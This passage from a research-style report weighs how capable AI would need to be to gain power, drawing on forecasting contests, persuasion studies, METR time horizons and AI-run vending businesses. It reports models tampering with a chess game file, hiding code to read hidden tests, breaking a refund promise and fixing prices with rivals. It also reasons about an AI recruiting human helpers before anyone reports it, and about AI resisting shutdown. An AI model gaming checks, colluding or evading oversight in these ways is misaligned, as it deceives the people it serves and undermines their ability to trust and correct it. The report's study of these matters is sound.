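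A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that occurred if the professionals had given it 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant human lead | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 54% |
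| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 60% |

The professionals' lead grew until mid-2025 and then almost disappeared within a year. Good Judgment's July 2026 claim that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" was true only of the contests before that spring.

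*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. The 0.26-point gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny compared with how much scores vary from question to question. The figures are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side, so they don't rule out a modest advantage for one of them.

Individual professionals still had an edge over individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten bots.

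The contests avoid Good Judgment's objections about old forecasts and isolated forecasters, but not the one about clients' questions, because every question has to be settled within a few months. It is also unclear how much the professionals relied on AI, since de Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. The contests may be closer to a comparison between AI alone and people with AI, which is the one Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. If so, people no longer add a measurable advantage on questions of this kind, but they don't yet make the results worse, as they eventually did in chess.

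Less formal contests have produced similar results. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and AI. A month earlier, in the Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander had judged the best people and the best bots too close to separate, with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and the humans slightly ahead elsewhere.

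### Predicting the results of a decision

The choice rule at the beginning of this report requires a planner to forecast what will happen *if* it takes a given action, while most tournament questions are about what will happen anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, though they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

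Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a government is more likely to raise interest rates when inflation is already rising. A forecaster asked whether prices will go up if the government raises rates may correctly answer "yes", even though the higher rates would slow the rise. The planner has to separate what the decision causes from what it reveals about the situation that led to it.

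Nobody can rerun a year in a country with a different interest rate to see whose forecast was right. The institute is therefore working with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game from that point as often as they like. If AI is equally good at ordinary and causal forecasts in the game, that would be encouraging for its use in planning, but governments and companies are harder to predict.

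### How much room there might be above parity

A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues gives a reason to expect little room above the best human forecasts. It compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office takings. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for films. The football model used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records.

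In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves says he thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than the best humans at forecasting. But he doesn't think this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's wider case. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill, so a tie doesn't show that the players are equally clever.

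In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander responds to the study itself by pointing out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game with a predictable winner. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between winning and losing teams. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so its advantage was still small.

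Alexander's better evidence comes from world events. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of someone who always said 50%. On Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, the professionals beat the same baseline by about 0.13, roughly three times the improvement that the sports results would suggest was possible. The limit on accuracy therefore varies between fields, but these scores don't show how far above the professionals it lies in any of them.

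In at least one field, AI progress, forecasters were clearly less accurate than they could have been. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated its progress most. AI experts did better. A better forecaster could have corrected an error that kept going in the same direction. However, AI forecasters have made the same error. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are famous open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

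### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander makes three rough estimates of how good an AI forecaster could become. Each assumes that the best possible AI will improve on people by as much as one past advance: from simple models to prediction markets, from ordinary superforecasters to a team of star forecasters called Samotsvety, or from human chess champions to today's chess programs. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the three AI forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

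Four points sounds trivial, but the average hides how useful the forecasts would be. Suppose the forecaster gives only two answers, *r* and 1 − *r*, equally often, and is well calibrated, so that events it gives 64% happen 64% of the time. Its average forecast for events that happen is

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

To average 54%, *r* has to be about 64%. The forecaster would be on the right side in 64% of cases where the market's odds were even.

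Now suppose a company considers 100 unrelated projects, each equally likely, by market estimates, to gain or lose a million dollars. Picking projects at random gains nothing on average. With the forecaster's help, the company carries out only the 50 or so projects that the forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of making money.

| Average forecast for events that happen | Calls on the right side | Average gain from 100 projects |
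|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% | $14 million |
| 56% | 67% | $17 million |
| 62% | 74% | $24 million |

Even with the lowest estimate, the company would have only about a 1% chance of losing money overall. If it considered ten projects and carried out five, the chance of a loss would be 25%, and for a single project, 36%. A small advantage in forecasting is therefore very valuable to a trader or a large company, but much less so to anyone whose plan depends on a few unrepeatable events. The calculation assumes that the forecaster's errors are independent. If the forecaster misjudges the economy, all 50 projects may fail together.

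Opponents and competitors limit the gain too. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Alexander stresses that the ceiling estimates are very uncertain. He guessed some of the values with rough arithmetic and help from AI, on a scale that isn't linear. Samotsvety chose which results to include in its published record. The chess estimate assumes that the best possible play is worth about three pawns more than a champion's, although Leela has beaten strong players from a much larger disadvantage. The figures help show what a modest advance would be worth, but we can't tell from them whether the true limit is lower or higher. Alexander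 puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

### AI against human persuaders

Experiments on persuasion have used weaker AI models than the forecasting contests of 2026 did, and have mostly compared them with amateurs. One of the most direct comparisons is a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues with 1,242 people in the United States. Participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a persuader in a chat window argued for one of the options. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

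Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 60% of the time when it was a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was therefore larger when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that weren't tied. Without those details it had no clear advantage. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, though results varied a lot between studies.

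In the largest experiments, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions 41–52% more than a short written message from the same model did. About a month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36–42% of the original change.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and different instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Developers could therefore still improve on the AI persuaders of the time, but the experiments included no human persuaders, so they don't show how the models compared with the best humans.

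None of this tests AI against a skilled negotiator, salesperson or fraudster. Reeves writes that he isn't convinced by responses from the latest models claiming that AI is already superhuman at persuasion.

### Acting against one's own interest

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which people can change without losing anything, so they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Schoenegger's quiz comes closest, because people who followed Claude to a wrong answer lost money. But they thought they were choosing the answer that would pay, so the quiz tested whether Claude could persuade people that a harmful choice was good for them, not whether it could persuade them to accept a harm they could see.

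Hiding the purpose of a job may be enough for an AI that needs human help, since a worker who doesn't know the purpose has no reason to refuse. Getting someone to betray an employer or hand over a password they know is important is much harder, and researchers can't ethically test this realistically, with serious consequences.

An AI could also make up for modest persuasive skill by approaching many people. If each person has an independent 1% chance of agreeing to help, an AI that contacts 300 people has a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But some of those who refuse will report the approach. If each person is five times as likely to report it as to agree, and the AI contacts them one at a time, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is one in six. To raise that chance to one half, the AI would have to make agreement as likely as a report, by persuading people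 better or by choosing more carefully whom to ask.

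## How AI agents perform on long tasks with many possible actions

Building a company or taking control of one takes hundreds of actions in a row, unlike shorter tasks such as answering a forecasting question or winning an argument. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Since 2025, researchers have given language models a goal, tools and a lot of freedom, and recorded how long the models keep making progress. The most careful measurements are of software tasks.

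### METR's measure of task length

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

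METR finds that length by fitting a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Despite its name, the time horizon isn't how long the agent works or how far ahead it plans. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

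Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data, together with the 80% horizon, the length at which an agent should succeed four times out of five:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
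| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

In METR's fit to models released since 2023, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, a sevenfold increase each year. Ajeya Cotra, who follows this progress closely, guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

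By spring, METR's test had almost too few long tasks to measure the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. On 20 November, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measuring what the models can do is also becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

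### The gap between 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is fine for a programmer who can throw away bad code and start again, but poor for a plan that allows only one attempt. In the table, the 80% horizon is 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and METR reports that the two have grown at very similar rates, so the gap isn't closing.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a rough estimate. The curve passes through 50% success at 17.4 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, which makes β about 0.8. It reaches 95% at about 27 minutes and 99% at about 3 minutes. These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but they show that a 17-hour horizon at 50% success implies little about work that has to go right the first time.

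If an agent ran the same small risk of failure in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual gaps between the two are wider because tasks of equal length differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

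### Checking and retrying

A plan with 20 steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only 36% of the time if every error is fatal. But an agent can often check a step and redo it. Suppose it gets a step right with probability *p* on each try, and a check catches a share *d* of its errors without ever rejecting correct work. The agent repeats the step until the result passes. The chance that the result it accepts is right is

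$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

With *p* at 95%, the chance of completing the whole plan is:

| Share of errors caught | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 59% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

With a check that catches 90% of its errors, an agent needs only about 105 attempted steps to finish a 100-step plan. On long plans, noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them.

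The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and GPT-5's results show that this is often false. If an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong however often it tries, then even with perfect checks it can finish at most 82% of 20-step plans and 37% of 100-step plans. It needs help or a different method for those steps. Retrying is also useless when the first attempt has spent the money or alerted an opponent.

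Good checks probably explain why Claude Opus 4.7 did so well on MirrorCode, a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that the model finished one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, far beyond any horizon in the table above. But the agent could check its work at any time by giving the original and its copy the same input and comparing the results, and few long projects have a finished version that allows this.

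### How far the figures carry over to other work

METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and can be graded by a program. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The people who set the completion times lacked an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might finish it sooner.

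How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

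Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty: going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend in METR's chart is strong evidence of rapid progress on this kind of work, but a time horizon of one week doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week.

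Models do worse on tests closer to ordinary office work. In one part of METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

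OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of agents show a similar pattern. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once, and that high-level planning was still rare.

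Ramez Naam, a writer and critic of the intelligence explosion, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the charts of task length are badly misleading. He uses an extrapolation that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculates that horizons on real work were 133 times shorter inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times shorter inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

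Some of that gap has little to do with ability. Naam's sources derived the 26.7 hours from scores on other tests and didn't measure it directly. An experienced employee may also need only 20 minutes for something that would take METR's contractors two hours, which shortens the horizon without making the AI any worse. And if one real request in five is impossible as stated, no agent or person can reach 80% on tasks of any length. These effects could plausibly account for a factor of several, but a factor of 33 seems too large for them to explain fully. The simplest reading is that agents are much less reliable where instructions are vague and no program can check the answer, as with most plans for companies and countries.

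### Project Vend

In a small example from 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder, Claudius chose what to sell, set the prices, managed the stock, searched the web and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

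The value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800 in about a month, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as Dutch specialities. But employees talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and then into giving discounts, so it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so, it insisted that it was a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

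A shopkeeper could avoid the worst of these mistakes by checking what an item cost before naming a price, which requires no strategy. None of the mistakes came from failing to think far enough ahead.

The second phase, with newer models, went much better. Claudius got software to track customers and orders, and the business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic, the business now rarely had a losing week. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

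Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set targets and enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the two agents sent each other messages about eternal transcendence at night. The manager ran on the same kind of model as Claudius, so it probably shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

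Customers could still manipulate the business, and Claudius had trouble following the law. It was ready to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions until someone mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine in late 2025 and persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's staff were friendlier testers. The difference suggests that making a profit from mostly cooperative customers is weak evidence of how an agent would do against people trying to beat it.

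### Vending-Bench

Unlike Project Vend, Andon Labs' simulated version, Vending-Bench, had a human competitor. In the original test, published by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in February 2025, the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and collects the money, while a program simulates the customers. Each task is easy, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can keep acting sensibly for months of simulated time. The second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or change the terms of a deal.

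| Test | Player | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Original (net worth) | One person, one run | $844 |
| Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 |
| Original | Grok 4 | $4,694 |
| Second version (bank balance) | Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| Second version | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Second version | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 |

The models beat the human in the original test, but the human baseline is weak because the person had no practice, stopped after five hours and played only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also unreliable, which its average doesn't show. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

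In bad runs, the models typically lost track of a small detail and never recovered. An agent would assume that an order had arrived on the promised date, fail to restock the machine, and then draw a wild conclusion from the failure. One decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson expected models to go wrong when their memory filled up, but found no clear connection. The person made a smaller profit but didn't collapse in this way.

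Later models have mostly stayed on course for the whole simulated year, which takes them thousands of messages. Gemini 3 Pro did well largely because it kept looking for suppliers with fair prices instead of settling for a bad one. So by early 2026, the best agents could stick to a simple strategy for what would be a long time for a person. This is easier than sticking to one for weeks in a real office, because nobody in the simulation makes a new kind of request, and a plan that worked in March will probably still work in September.

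Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy in the second version would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. The estimate is a calculation that no person has confirmed by playing a full year.

### What the shops suggest about an AI chief executive

These businesses are tiny, but they bear on whether an AI chief executive would have an advantage over a person with AI advisers. Barak and Edelman argued that it would have this advantage only if its strategies were too elaborate for a board to follow. But the agents made money by haggling, comparing suppliers and checking costs, which anyone can understand, and lost it by being too accommodating and relying on false information.

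This supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about mysterious business genius more than it supports their conclusion. An AI could beat a human manager by doing ordinary things well and without rest. If a thousand shops each earned 5% more because an AI checked every invoice, their owner would gain a great deal without any clever plan. ORION's savings came from small gains of this kind. A test would compare an AI in sole charge, a competent manager, and the same manager with AI help, all running similar businesses for at least a year. Until someone does this, the shops run so far show only that agents went from losing money to making some within a year, mostly under favorable conditions.

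### Winning at chess by changing the board

Agents with wide freedom sometimes reach their goals by means the designers didn't intend. In February 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, though the researchers hadn't suggested it. Other models, such as GPT-4o, tried it only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work.

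In one run against the chess engine Stockfish, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It had access to a command line, which allows far more actions than a chessboard, and used it to edit the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly behind. Stockfish then resigned. Tampering succeeded in only about 6% of o1-preview's games, but o1-preview had almost no chance of winning by playing chess.

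METR (2026) saw similar behaviour in June when it ran software tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For example, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. In August 2026, METR also published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

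### Planning or wide search

Such actions could come from planning better than people can, or just from trying more options than people expected. Blind search can't explain the chess result, because a model typing random commands would almost never produce a legal position that makes Stockfish resign. The model had to understand what the file did and predict how the program would react to a change. But the plan was only a few steps long, and any programmer could have thought of it. Human players usually leave the file alone because they know they aren't supposed to edit it.

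Most of what the business agents did was also familiar. In the second version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a variant where several agents compete, it persuaded its rivals to agree on prices. Shopkeepers have long used both tricks. The agents surprised people by using options that people had assumed were ruled out. This is a reason to take a large action space seriously even when the agent's planning is ordinary.

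GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on the hidden tests is more impressive because it had to give up part of an early submission to learn something useful for a later one. Still, skilled security engineers do this kind of work professionally. Showing that an agent plans better than human experts would require a case where experts could examine the situation in advance, with enough time and a strong incentive, and still miss what the agent then did. The recent mathematical proofs come close, but their goal was precise and a program could check every step.

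Records of cheating are also a biased sample, because reviewers can only flag tricks they recognise. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, and it judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If an agent found a trick that the reviewers couldn't understand, the run would probably count as an ordinary success.

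## What "powerful enough" would require

The AI agent Claudius made a profit from its vending business when most of its customers were cooperative. A similar agent ended up more than $1,000 in debt after reporters set out to trick it. Whether such an agent is powerful enough to run a shop therefore depends partly on how its customers behave.

How powerful an AI would need to be depends on its goal, its opposition, the resources it starts with and the time it has. The chess engine Stockfish can beat anyone from an equal position, but it lost to an amateur when it started without its queen. When Leela, another chess engine, started without a rook, it did better in fast games than in games where people had 90 minutes to think.

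Familiar labels don't supply these details. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022. *The term AGI is almost useless* (Toner, 2026) points out that the first version of ChatGPT was already meaningfully general but below human level in most ways.

### Lists of abilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the kind of AI he considers worth worrying about in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has three properties:

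- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It must be good enough to automate those tasks almost fully.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what gaining or losing power over people and things would lead to.

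AlphaGo has the second property, agentic planning, but lacks the third, strategic awareness, because its world model covers only a Go board. To check for strategic awareness, a tester could ask what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. A strategically aware system would answer about as well as a person and use the same knowledge when it plans. Today's best language-model agents plan, and they know what computers and off switches are. Advanced capability is the property they most clearly lack. They have solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had managed to solve, but none of the fields on Carlsmith's list is almost fully automated.

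Carlsmith chose these properties to avoid missing dangerous systems, so a system could have all three and still not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient, because success also depends on the opposition. In hacking, for example, an AI has to beat the defences in place at the time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, studied fixes that hadn't yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The same skill would have been much less useful if users had received the fixes sooner.

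Yudkowsky gives a longer list in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, which divides abilities into two groups. Some matter once they reach a fixed level, however good people are at the same thing. For instance, an AI would try to stop people from switching it off once it knew that it ran on a computer with an off switch and could reason backwards from its goals to actions in many fields. Others, such as manipulating people or finding strategies they hadn't considered, matter only relative to human ability.

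Yudkowsky says that "advanced agent" has no neat necessary-and-sufficient definition. The list is mainly useful for linking particular abilities to particular dangers, so researchers can test for each ability separately. It is less helpful for judging how much of an ability is enough. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000", or defeat the world's combined armies with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. These examples state a goal, an opponent, starting resources and a time limit, but Arbital gives no way to work out how capable an AI would need to be to do either. Arbital compares them with a superhuman Go program that gives the best human a two-stone start and still wins. KataGo lost such a match 2–1 in July 2026.

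### Choices that no human can improve on

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives an exact definition of efficiency, one item on Yudkowsky's list. An agent is efficient relative to a group of people if it never makes a real error that they can systematically predict.

The first half of the definition concerns beliefs. Let *X* be a quantity, $\hat{X}$ the agent's estimate of it, and *I* everything the people know before they learn the answer. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to them if

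$$\mathbb{E}\left[X-\hat{X}\mid I\right]=0$$

The agent can still make large errors, as long as people can't predict their direction. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. Share prices in large markets come close to this over short periods. They often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which ones will rise 10% next month.

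The second half concerns choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient if, given the available information, its plan always serves its own objective at least as well as the best plan people can think of. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient at chess, and assume that a surprising move is a good one.

Companies don't meet this standard. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. Claudius fell much further short, since it sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and almost anyone could have done better.

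To test for efficiency, people could write down the changes they would make to an agent's decisions before anyone knows the results, then check whether those changes would have helped on average. According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, people without computers can no longer find any systematic error in a chess engine's moves. But efficiency is a demanding standard, and neither Stockfish nor KataGo meets it in every position, though both are superhuman in ordinary games. When Stockfish played without its queen, it passed up traps that would have worked on an amateur, and titotal noticed part of this during the games. People attacking KataGo have learned to lead it into an error they know it will make.

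Efficiency doesn't measure how much an agent can achieve. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient, yet it can only draw against a careful child. Similarly, an efficient agent that has no money and is closely supervised might have only bad options.

A commenter on Arbital also objects that efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people care about, but almost none of them require it. An AI that was worse than people at half of all tasks could still cause serious trouble with the other half. In reply, another commenter concedes that arguments often assume efficiency when they need less, but defends the concept as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will overlook a plan they thought of in five minutes.

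### How long the human experts get

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a graded measure of AI capability. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. For example, a one-minute AGI would need to be able to answer questions about a short video, a one-day AGI to negotiate business deals and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI to found a startup or supervise a large project.

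Ngo extends the measure to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

Researchers can test the lower levels by giving the same sample of tasks to a system and to experts who have a time limit. METR's task lengths look similar to these levels but are easier to reach, because they come mostly from software tasks and require success only half the time. A model that can finish a week-long programming task may therefore be well below a one-week AGI. Nobody can run the test for the highest level, since humanity won't spend a year on sample problems. Famous open questions in mathematics are the closest substitute, because many people have already spent decades on them, but they cover only one of the many kinds of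 tasks in Ngo's definition.

Some of Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025 have held up well. He expected that the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. METR put the best models' 80% time horizon at about an hour then, which is consistent with his prediction. He also expected AI to write better real-world plans than any one person across a wide range of fields, but he thought this would matter little because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

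A commenter objects that an expert's quick answers can depend on months of earlier work. After a month or two helping to design an unusual laser sensor, the commenter could immediately list the consequences of a design change. Ngo replies that a fair comparison would count the whole month of research. That seems right, but it means *t* has to include the time people spend learning, which for a surgeon or a mathematician is many years.

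The measure also assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. It covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't account for the system's money or hardware. An AI could outperform any company at planning a factory but have no means of building one.

### Enough advantage to dominate the world

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this level depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from every later attack. An AI that killed millions of people and was then destroyed would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so the threshold is too strict for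 deciding when AI becomes dangerous.

The definition leaves out which abilities would produce the advantage, and there is no obvious way to recognise it beforehand. Even historical cases are disputed. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one reader cites the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others reply that disease weakened the empires and that many local rebels joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answers that an AI could win allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between humans. The first reader also suggests that the United States may have had a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Someone replies that losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its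 territory, army and industry in 1941–42.

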